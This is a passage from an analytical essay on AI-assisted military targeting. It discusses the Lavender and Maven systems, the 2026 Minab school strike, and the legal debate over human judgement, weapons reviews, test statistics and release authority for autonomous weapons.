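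The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. The 20-second figure is much less certain. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny it. But Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

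Elliott suggests that both sides may be telling the truth, with the IDF describing how the process should work and the sources describing how it worked in the first weeks. This is plausible, but it depends on the same unnamed sources, as Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in a reply. Elliott also argues that the bombing was too fast for diligent legal review. The Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time. This pace shows haste, but it doesn't confirm the alleged 20-second check, because ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have had nearly 17 minutes for each. Cox adds that a lawyer need not review every target.

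If reviews were that short, the software was probably only part of the cause. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts. Commanders could reduce the pressure and fatigue without changing the software.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The US equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven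 to identify the most important targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That is an average across the whole campaign and doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target. If 50 officers had worked around the clock on separate targets, they could have spent about 72 minutes on each. There appear to be no public figures for how many people reviewed the list or how long they took.

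One of the strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, according to Military Times, while a UN fact-finding mission later reported 157. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

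Most of what is known about the error behind the Minab school strike comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. They blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that staff using Maven had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site.

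Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It says there is no evidence for this, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision, and cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target. The military's own records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so such a recommendation would not mean that the AI chose a school. The public still does not know who approved the strike, what was on that person's screen, or how long they looked at it. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington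 Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed humans rather than AI. They are probably right about where the error began, but the way people and software worked together may also have been at fault. The article points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If the software and its reviewer rely on the same old record, even a conscientious reviewer adds almost nothing. Two minutes with a recent satellite picture or the school's website might have done more to save the school than an hour studying that record.

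### When does approval stop being a judgement?

In both cases, people formally approved the strikes. Even Abraham's sources do not allege that Lavender launched attacks by itself, and US commanders say that people made the decisions in Iran. A rule requiring only human approval would have permitted both arrangements.

The law of war requires more than formal approval of an attack. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. When in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school is not in military use. Israel and the United States have not ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC considers the duty to verify customary law as well.

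"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A platoon under fire can do less checking than a headquarters planning a campaign. This flexibility is a problem for the one-to-many model because the attacker often sets the pace that makes checking hard. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault on Iran left less time to finalise targets. Such an order can make military sense because missile launchers and commanders may scatter after the first hours. But staff can check fixed targets, such as long-standing buildings, weeks before a war or leave them until the second day, so a shortage of time that the attacker created is a poor reason to skip those checks.

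A shortage of people would not have made longer reviews impossible for a large army. If analysts had spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names, the work would have taken about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would have taken almost 6,200 hours, or about 15 eight-hour days for 50 analysts. That would have slowed the campaign, and ten minutes might still not be enough to establish that someone belongs to an armed group.

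Just Security, an online law journal, uses Minab to examine the legal consequences of a strike based on wrong intelligence. Whether an honest mistake breaches the duty to verify depends on what the attacker could have checked but did not. The 2019 note matters a great deal here because the information existed inside the US government, and officials told Bloomberg that the signs of change at the site were clear. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, and the White House responded by dismissing the work of the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

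How long a reviewer needs to make a judgement, rather than give a formal approval, depends on the target and the evidence. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a tank in an empty desert from live video, but not to decide from phone records whether a man is a fighter. An approval is a judgement only if the reviewer could have refused for a reason connected with the target. As with a veto, the reviewer needs time and a source of information other than the software, but also needs superiors who accept refusals. A legal justification drafted by the same system that ranked the target is not independent information.

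Armies can test whether reviewers are really checking targets by slipping proposals known to be wrong into the queue, blocking them from leading to a strike, and recording how many the reviewers reject. The ordinary rejection rate is less informative, because a reviewer who approves 99 proposals out of 100 may be careless or may have excellent software. If reviewers approve the planted errors about as readily as the genuine targets, their approval has become a formality.

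More automation could also help with verification. Targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, according to NDTV. Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Such a tool would give the reviewer a specific reason to examine one proposal in a queue of many that look alike. But it could also encourage misplaced trust if staff assume that any target without a warning is safe to strike.

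Commanders can also reduce the number of proposals. In the ten-weapon example, one reviewer can keep up with eight weapons, so taking two out of the search would let the reviewer look at every proposal. With only 30 seconds for each and no breaks, the reviewer would still miss some of the mistakes.

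## Does the law of war require a person to decide on each attack?

No treaty states that a person must decide on each attack. Lawyers who see such a duty infer it from the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which states wrote into Additional Protocol I in 1977 with soldiers, bombs and shells in mind. Those who hold the effects view read these rules as requiring a result, so an army may use a weapon that distinguishes civilians from military targets well enough, provided that a person lawfully decided to launch it. Those who hold the judgement view read the rules as requiring people to weigh each attack, close enough to the event for their judgement to fit the facts. Those who hold the dignity view object to killing by machine, however accurate the machine is.

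### Is it enough to hit the right targets?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* presents a simple form of the effects view, in which the rule of distinction regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. A sensor that cannot tell a fishing boat from a warship would be unacceptable in a busy strait but might be acceptable in waters that civilians have left.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, extends the argument to Article 57 of the Protocol, which sets out the duties to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and cancel unlawful attacks. Jensen argues that the article requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. Jensen also thinks states disagree too widely about the human role in targeting for anyone to claim that the law already prohibits leaving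 targeting to machines.

The US government reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In a 2017 working paper, the U.S. Department of Defense said that the duties bind states and people, so the weapon need not make any legal determination. For example, soldiers who lay an anti-tank mine must have good reason to expect lawful results, though the mine itself cannot assess the law. Jensen would let a capable machine do the legal analysis, whereas the United States leaves it to the people who use the weapon. The United States repeated in its 2024 submission that legality depends on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do.

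Supporters of the effects view often compare machines with soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin pointed to soldiers' poor record of obeying the law and argued that robots could do better because they feel no fear or anger (described in Amoroso and Tamburrini, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, 2020). Corn goes further and calls the soldier an autonomous weapon system. Commanders can never be certain what a soldier will do, but they may lawfully send soldiers into battle because training and discipline make unlawful conduct unlikely, so on this view it would be strange to demand perfection from machines.

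Corn demands more confidence in the machine than in the soldier, for two reasons. Engineers can examine software more thoroughly than anyone can examine a person, whose bad judgement may stay hidden until it leads to a crime. Commanders also cannot train or discipline a weapon after they receive it. But if nobody can measure how likely soldiers are to break the law, as Corn largely accepts, it is hard to show that a weapon meets this higher standard.

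Another weakness of the comparison is that soldiers make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of a program makes the same ones. If the program confused tanks with one kind of farm machine, every weapon using it would repeat the mistake until somebody noticed.

Accuracy is also only part of what the law requires. A weapon could recognise tanks perfectly and still fire while a school bus was passing one. The effects view is strongest where hitting the right object is nearly all that matters, as with missiles at sea, and much weaker where someone must weigh a target's value against the harm to the people around it.

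### Which judgements belong to people?

The ICRC is the best-known defender of the judgement view. It starts from the wording of Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can obey the law only through people. It concludes that people may use machines for technical tasks but must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful.

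Whether a civilian may be attacked can depend on the civilian's intent. In the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps legal protection, but temporarily loses it if the theft is meant to help the enemy. A camera would record the same actions in both cases. The military advantage from an attack also depends on events that the weapon cannot observe. Destroying a radar may be very valuable an hour before an air raid and nearly worthless after the raid has been called off.

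In 2019, the states in the Geneva expert group agreed that human judgement is essential to ensuring that autonomous weapons comply with the law. This supports the ICRC's position, but the agreed wording does not specify when a person must exercise that judgement or whether they must do so for each target. It is therefore compatible with Jensen's observation that states have not accepted a duty to involve people in selecting and engaging targets.

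Sari replies that Article 57 identifies who must carry out the checks but does not restrict the means they use. Similarly, a law that requires drivers to obey the speed limit does not forbid cruise control. Sari's reading of the text is more convincing, although the drafters had little reason to consider the question in 1977. Jensen quotes another reply, from the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the law's focus on people a product of history and wants to explore alternatives. This is a better argument for changing the law than for the claim that it already permits machines to take over.

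Sari also argues that the ICRC's position is inconsistent. If only people may make the legal determinations, nobody can finish verifying a target that the weapon finds after launch, so every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC would allow such weapons against some objects under strict limits. Sari concludes that the weapon may do part of the verification.

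How much a person's earlier decision settles about what is attacked depends on the weapon. With the Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load their signals into the weapon and set the required level of certainty. The weapon then only has to match a signal. Sari contrasts this with an arrangement modelled on the Spice-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition, in which the weapon searches for several kinds of target and ranks what it finds. It would rely on learned visual features that tend to accompany the legally relevant ones, so the person's earlier decision would settle much less about what it attacks.

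Existing law gives some support for judging each attack on current facts. Sari cites the war crimes case against Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The appeal judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful, and looked at who was targeted in specific incidents. Under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting a target on an approved list is not enough, because attackers must keep reassessing it until they strike. The judgment and the manuals don't settle whether a machine may do the last check, but they make it hard to defend an approval that no person or machine updates.

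Proportionality, which also has to wait until the weapon finds its target, is harder to share with a machine. Sari sees three possible solutions:

- The weapon can send its pictures to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack and needs a working link.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself. Sari doubts that current AI can do this, and a weapon carries far less computing power than a headquarters. It would also be difficult to test, since experienced commanders may disagree about the right answer.
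- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This avoids the hardest judgements, but the enemy could protect a tank by parking it beside a farmhouse.

The third solution is attractive for weapons without a link, but it works only if the weapon reliably detects the civilians. It also does little to protect people hidden inside buildings.

The law probably does not require a new human decision before every strike. It does require people to have good grounds, at the last moment they can intervene, for expecting each strike to be lawful. Those grounds may hold for hours when the target is a warship in an empty sea, but only for seconds when it is a truck in a market. According to the ICRC, an attacker cannot use a weapon's speed to excuse a missed precaution if another feasible choice would have let a person intervene. In a town, these duties will often require a person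 to examine each target, even though no general rule requires it.

### Is it an indignity to die by a machine's choice?

In a 2013 report that Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that only people should make decisions to take human life, and that leaving them to machines is an affront to human dignity. This dignity objection applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and better sensors would not resolve it. On this view, killing in war should at least involve someone who recognises the target as a human being and makes the decision to kill, and software that matches a moving shape to a target profile does neither.

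Artillery crews also kill people they never see. Defenders of the dignity view can reply that a gunner at least decided to attack the people in a particular trench, whereas a commander who approves an area and a target class decides to attack whoever in that area fits the class. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. If dignity required personal recognition of each victim, it would rule out much of the shelling and bombing that the law allows.

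The view could also lead to more deaths. If autonomous weapons would kill five civilians in an operation where soldiers would kill ten, a strict ban on machine killing would mean five more civilian deaths. Defenders of the ban could reply that some acts, such as torture, are wrong even when they would save lives. Whether killing by machine is wrong in that way is a moral question that accuracy tests cannot settle.

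The dignity view is weak as an account of current law. Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions forbids "outrages upon personal dignity", but it protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting. Some lawyers rely instead on the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. The ICRC leaves this clause and the ethical objections out of its legal analysis.

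The view is stronger as a reason for a new rule. States have banned blinding laser weapons, and many have banned anti-personnel mines, while similar technology remains lawful against equipment. The ICRC (2026) again proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Those objects include tanks, which may have several people inside. If dying by a machine's choice is an indignity, a tank's crew suffer it as much as the infantry walking alongside. A rule based consistently on dignity would have to limit autonomous attacks to objects with nobody aboard, such as missiles and drones.

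### Should the required control vary with the weapon?

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to satisfy all these concerns. They argue that human control should stop malfunctions from harming civilians, keep someone legally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. They reject three rules that would treat every weapon alike. Fixing the area, period and targets beforehand is not enough, because civilians may enter the area after launch. Forbidding all autonomy would outlaw defensive guns that few people object to. Requiring only that a person be able to veto attacks would invite automation bias and permit weapons too fast for anyone to stop.

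They propose strict human control as the default, with exceptions that states would agree on for particular weapons and uses. The exceptions would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is. They describe the amount of control with a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1 a person selects the target and starts the attack, and at level 5 the weapon does both within limits set beforehand. The default would be level 1 or 2. The table applies the scale to the deployment models.

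| Model | Level of control | Result under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval model | 2 if a person chooses among suggested targets; 3 if a person approves the software's selection | Level 2 meets the default; level 3 needs an exception, for example for planned attacks on known targets |
| Veto model | 4: software selects and attacks unless a person stops it | Acceptable by exception for defence against objects such as missiles |
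| Terminal guidance model | 1: a person selects the target | Meets the default |
| Area authorisation model | 5: software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Unacceptable unless the area and period are so small that the choice of targets is still a person's |
| One-to-many model | 1 to 5, depending on the model it is combined with | Depends on that model; swarming is a reason for stricter control |

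The proposal fits the evidence on air defence well, since it would allow control by veto against missiles at sea but not against vehicles in a city. It is stricter than the ICRC on area authorisation. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Harpy because it can search for hours while civilians move into the area, although its target class is narrow. Britain's Royal Air Force faced a related problem with its Brimstone missile, which originally searched for targets by itself. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit that version, and in 2007 the air force asked for a modification that let aircrew pick the target with a laser.

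The scale is less useful for judging the quality of control. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving each name on a list would be at level 3, which ranks above the crew of a ship's defensive gun at level 4, although the gun may present far less danger to civilians. Terminal guidance meets the default whether the weapon flies without a link for five seconds or an hour. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn against merely formal supervision, but a usable rule would also need to cover how much time and information the reviewer has, and how long passes between the decision and the strike.

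Their default would also change the law. States may generally use a weapon unless a rule prohibits the weapon or the way they use it. This proposal would prohibit the looser forms of control until states agreed to allow them. The United States also holds that no single level of control suits every weapon, but it leaves the choice to national policy and commanders. Without an international agreement, the main legal check before a weapon reaches those commanders is a weapons review.

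### Who checks the weapon before anyone uses it?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The review must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". A state that buys a foreign weapon must therefore do its own review, even if the seller has already done one. The United States is not a party, but according to Corn it began requiring reviews about two years before the Protocol. Corn thinks that the duty arguably binds all states as customary law, but that very few have a robust review programme.

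Reviewers first check whether a specific treaty bans the weapon, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They also ask whether it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. They assess its normal or expected use, not every possible use. Reviewers could approve a weapon for some uses only, such as against ships in open water but not against vehicles on land.

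The review settles relatively little for a rifle, because its lawful use depends mainly on the soldier who later aims it. Corn argues that autonomy shifts the decisive legal work to before fielding, since the commander who launches the weapon has little influence over what it does next. Corn therefore wants developers to define the weapon's task precisely, and lawyers to understand the software well enough to question it. An order to "suppress air defences in open country" is specific enough for reviewers to test, unlike an order to "attack enemy forces".

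The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if a modification changes its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. With software, such changes can be frequent and hard to see. A developer might add pictures of a new enemy vehicle to a drone's training data, and the updated program might recognise that vehicle but also begin to confuse buses with rocket launchers, while the drone looked the same. Sari notes that the Spice-250's maker describes it as learning the characteristics of targets before a strike. If a weapon adjusted its own target profiles or certainty thresholds, it could begin to select targets differently from the way reviewers had approved.

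A weapon's surroundings can change even when its software does not. An enemy may disguise its trucks, snow may alter what a camera records, or refugees may start using a road that was empty during the tests. Article 36 refers to new weapons, so it is less clear that these changes require another formal review. But the duties of distinction and precaution still apply, and a commander who knows that conditions have changed cannot rely on a review that covered only the expected ones.

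A state could require a new legal review only for software changes that affect target selection, because a full review of every correction would be unworkable and could delay repairs that make the weapon safer. It could also attach conditions to the original approval, such as permitted terrain and target classes, so that commanders would know when they were using the weapon outside the conditions reviewers had examined. Each state would still judge its own weapons, and the ICRC does not regard reviews as a substitute for agreed international limits.

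### How many tests are enough?

A reviewer will want to know how often the weapon attacks something it should not. Suppose that it does so with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that remains compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

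(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When there are many trials, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. When there are very few trials, the reviewer needs the exact equation, by which three clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

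Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. In the earlier example of a weapon searching for 10 tanks among 400 civilian vehicles, the weapon would attack an average of 0.4 civilian vehicles in the first hour, with about one chance in three of attacking at least one. The reviewer must therefore know whether an error rate is per vehicle examined or per attack. The two are very different, because a weapon may examine hundreds of vehicles for each one it attacks.

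Instead of firing 3,000 missiles, testers can fly the sensor and software over traffic without a warhead and record what the weapon would have attacked. Simulations can add many more cases, but they may leave out unusual objects that the designers failed to consider.

Making trials independent is harder than running many of them. If testers film 30 scenes and fly over each one 100 times, they have 3,000 trials but perhaps little more information than from 30. In the worst case, the trials would show only that the failure rate is below a limit close to 10%, rather than 0.1%. The trials must also resemble actual use. Three thousand passes over a desert road without a failure reveal little about how the weapon would perform on a market street. They also can't show whether it confuses tanks with a farm machine that never appeared in the tests.

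Strictly, an update to target recognition restarts the count of error-free trials, because the old trials tested a different program. With monthly updates, a developer would need about 100 new error-free trials a day to keep showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Running the new version on recordings of old trials takes little effort and can catch many newly introduced errors. But if developers adjust the software until it passes those recordings, passing is weak evidence of how it will perform on unfamiliar streets, so reviewers need some recordings that the developers have never seen.

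## Who may authorise release, and at what level of command?

A weapons review determines which uses of a weapon are acceptable, but someone must still order each use. Release authority is the power to give that order for a particular weapon, held at a stated level of command. It is separate from the senior approval that the United States normally requires before anyone develops or fields an autonomous weapon.

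The US Army's levels of command rise from the battalion (several hundred soldiers) to the brigade (several thousand), the division (ten thousand or more) and the corps (several divisions). A joint task force combines units from different services for one operation. Its commander reports to a combatant commander, typically the general or admiral in charge of US forces in a region such as the Middle East. Higher headquarters have more lawyers and intelligence staff, and a better sense of an attack's political consequences. They are also further from the fighting, and a unit that needs their permission may be unable to reach them.

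### Mines, missiles and squad drones

Landmines are a useful precedent because they also attack targets that nobody has found beforehand. Under the interim policy of the Department of War (2025), combatant commanders may approve the use of mines in a major contingency or other exceptional circumstances, and they inform the defence secretary afterwards. The policy sets no geographic limits, but every mine must destroy itself within 30 days. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) had already given combatant commanders this power. The Biden administration later introduced its own policy on anti-personnel mines, which President Trump has rescinded. A memorandum can therefore change who may release a weapon without any change to the weapon itself.

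Lower levels of command divide the rest of the decision between them. According to *Obstacle Planning at Task-Force Level and Below*, a chapter of an Army field manual, corps, divisions and brigades grant the authority to lay obstacles, and smaller units decide exactly where to put them. A unit needs permission twice for scatterable mines, which aircraft, artillery or vehicles spread over an area. According to *Scatterable Minefield Request*, on the unofficial training website Army Study Guide, the unit first asks to plan the minefield. It then needs release authority, which the higher commander normally grants after the unit sends a warning 30 minutes before laying the mines. The rules are looser for a small protective minefield that soldiers lay by hand and pick up when they leave. A brigade commander can let a battalion or company commander authorise one for a particular mission.

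Deveraux cites the Army Tactical Missile System, a ballistic missile fired from a truck, as another weapon whose release authority depends on the theatre of war. The missile can land far beyond the area where a brigade is fighting, and it may hit something that another headquarters is watching or that political leaders want left alone.

Recent US policy has moved several kinds of decision down the chain of command. Under the Biden administration, the Joint Staff and the executive branch vetted planned air strikes, according to CBS News. CBS also reported that commanders now have more freedom, which Defense Secretary Hegseth has confirmed. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered that every Army squad, a unit of about nine soldiers, have small one-way attack drones by the end of the 2026 fiscal year (Breaking Defense, 2025). These drones need not be autonomous, but software that chooses targets could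 turn some of them into autonomous weapons. If that happened, a rule that a general must approve each launch would be very hard to follow.

### Deveraux's four conditions

Deveraux's framework starts from a gap in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which explains how to get a new weapon approved but gives commanders little guidance on when they may use it. The directive relies on the word "appropriate", using it nearly two dozen times. Deveraux wants policy to state plainly what a commander must do before a launch, under four headings: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

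Certification means that the people who plan and operate these weapons have a formal qualification. One organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be responsible for training and doctrine. Soldiers would take courses and then be evaluated on simulated missions, much as the Army already trains the observers who direct air and artillery strikes.

Under Deveraux's proposal, the authority to release would depend on the weapon and the theatre. A joint task force or division would control the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for the defence secretary or a combatant commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that units seldom use. Current landmine policy requires approval at a higher level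 than Deveraux proposes, although Deveraux offers scatterable mines as a model.

The level of command required to authorise release should probably depend more on the expected civilian harm and political consequences than on how far the weapon flies. Distance is a rough guide to how much control a weapon needs, because deep in enemy territory communications are worse and nobody may see the result. But a short-range weapon searching the edge of a town may endanger far more civilians than a long-range one searching a desert.

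For restrictions, Deveraux prefers limits set for each mission to broad prohibitions. A planning checklist would require the staff to specify:

- the flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack, and how long it may operate without human contact;
- the permitted target classes for each weapon and phase of the operation, using a chart like the one that artillery planners already use;
- the tactical reasons for using an autonomous weapon, such as poor communications, a lack of air support or a unit in desperate trouble.

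The last item is especially useful because it requires the commander to explain why a more closely supervised weapon would not do. The checklist omits how many civilian vehicles the weapon is likely to examine and how often it mistakes one for a target. Ordinary legal planning should cover civilian harm, but these two numbers should still appear alongside the flight path, because they determined most of the result in the earlier example of 10 tanks among 400 civilian vehicles.

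Under accountability, units would report incidents and investigators would have the technical knowledge to find the cause. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps, like the Pentagon's for aviation safety, so that all units could learn from an error in one and correct it. Whether a commander could face criminal charges is a separate question.

### One attack under the four conditions

One of Deveraux's hypothetical missions is a coordinated attack on the enemy's command posts and long-range artillery. The headquarters has enough reconnaissance aircraft and crews to watch only a few areas, so it sends autonomous weapons to search other areas deep behind the front, where communications are poor. The weapons might look for the distinctive features of a rocket launcher, or for tents that give off strong radio signals.

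The certified personnel would be the planners at the headquarters. Under Deveraux's grading, a division or joint task force would hold release authority. Theatre standing orders could set out how to establish search areas. The planners could limit the search to places where they suspect the enemy is hiding, and to certain times, such as when friendly aircraft are most vulnerable. A weapon that found nothing would return or destroy itself. The headquarters would track the weapons and report any that behaved strangely.

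The mission also exposes a weakness in the framework, because errors can't be investigated if nobody notices them. Deveraux accepts that many of the strikes would go unobserved and that the headquarters might struggle to assess the damage promptly. A field hospital, like a command post, may consist of tents and use radios. If a weapon hit a hospital, the headquarters might record a destroyed command post and send out the next weapons with the same target profile. The planners could reduce this risk by using only the rocket launcher profile, which fits fewer civilian objects, and by setting aside reconnaissance flights to inspect a random sample of the strikes.

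### Is one deliberate decision enough?

Deveraux draws on *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), in which Work, a former deputy defence secretary, sets out seven principles for using such weapons. The most important for release authority is a test of whether people have exercised enough judgement. A weapon passes if its choice of target and its attack follow directly from "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". After that decision, the commander may choose whether to keep a person supervising the weapon.

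Work argues that supervision should be optional, using the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each one picks out a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. If a person had to approve every attack, the bomb would need 40 operators. Work argues that such a rule could lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, which might harm more civilians. Work also reports that target misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes.

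The example is convincing for weapons that act within seconds over a small area. But Work's test has no limit on area or time, and another weapon in the same paper shows why that matters. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which the Pentagon never fielded for fear of unintended engagements, could fly about 110 kilometres and then search 160 square kilometres. The bomb covers about 460 by 150 metres, so the submunition's search area was roughly 2,300 times as large. Every launch would have begun with a deliberate human decision, but in this case, at least, the Pentagon did not accept that as a substitute for contact with the weapon after launch. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

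Work's other principles make the test stricter. Whoever authorises an attack must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. A commander who knows almost nothing about who is in the search area therefore cannot make a valid decision, however deliberate it is. Commanders must also act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected. But if the weapon has no communications link, that evidence may arrive only after the mission, when commanders can only prevent further launches.

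### Settling the orders in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a more thorough form of preparation, an "advance control directive" that would record what a commander has authorised an autonomous weapon to do when it is out of contact or acting too fast for people to follow. Devitt models it on the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

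The commander would prepare by rehearsing the mission in simulation at a human pace. The simulation would slow down a missile engagement that lasts seconds, to give the commander time to think through each decision, and speed up a long underwater patrol, to keep the commander alert. Lawyers, engineers and experienced operators would help.

The finished directive would describe the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out and the laws that apply. It would record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the people giving the orders. It would also cover safety, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the weapon must keep for later review.

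The commander who signs the directive would need detailed knowledge of the weapon. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand the main decisions and limits in every directive below them, and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. A general who delegated a decision to a brigade would therefore still have to learn what the brigade had authorised. Devitt also argues that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information cannot give meaningful approval, just as a patient who hears only part of the prognosis cannot give informed consent.

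Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations rarely cover the situation that arises. Military plans have the same problem. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led to disaster for the British.

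Devitt replies that a weapon, unlike a patient, will not change its mind about the agreement, and that its commander can restrict it to a few functions that people can plan for. The restriction is a good answer, but the weapon's obedience is not, because a weapon that follows its instructions exactly may do the wrong thing if circumstances have changed. Relatives and doctors can also interpret a directive in light of the patient's condition that day, but nobody can do this for a weapon without a link.

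### Can judgement beforehand replace supervision later?

Deveraux, Work and Devitt all assume that enough good judgement before a launch can replace supervision after it. They are right that the earlier judgement is often better. A planning staff may have hours, legal advice and several sources of intelligence, while the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and a misleading symbol on a screen. Careful planning will usually protect more people than a hurried veto.

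A planner may know that few civilians use a certain road at night, but only a supervisor can notice that tonight it is full of refugees. Planning therefore replaces supervision best when little can change before the strike, as with submunitions that fall for a few seconds or a short search of empty sea. It is a poor substitute when a weapon spends hours over a populated area.

It also depends on whether the people who set the limits pay attention to the right facts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a fictional confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Their recommendations included rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's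 level of training.

Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. That is worrying, because a commander should consider both accuracy and training before loosening control. However, the sample was small. If the organisers divided the teams evenly, each comparison was between 24 teams and 24 others, and the game could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more in how many teams chose an option. The result is a reason to doubt that experts will give accuracy enough weight unless the rules require it, though it does not prove that they ignore it. A policy could, for example, set a maximum search time for each tested error rate instead of leaving that to the staff's judgement.

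### Can an autonomous weapon start a wider war?

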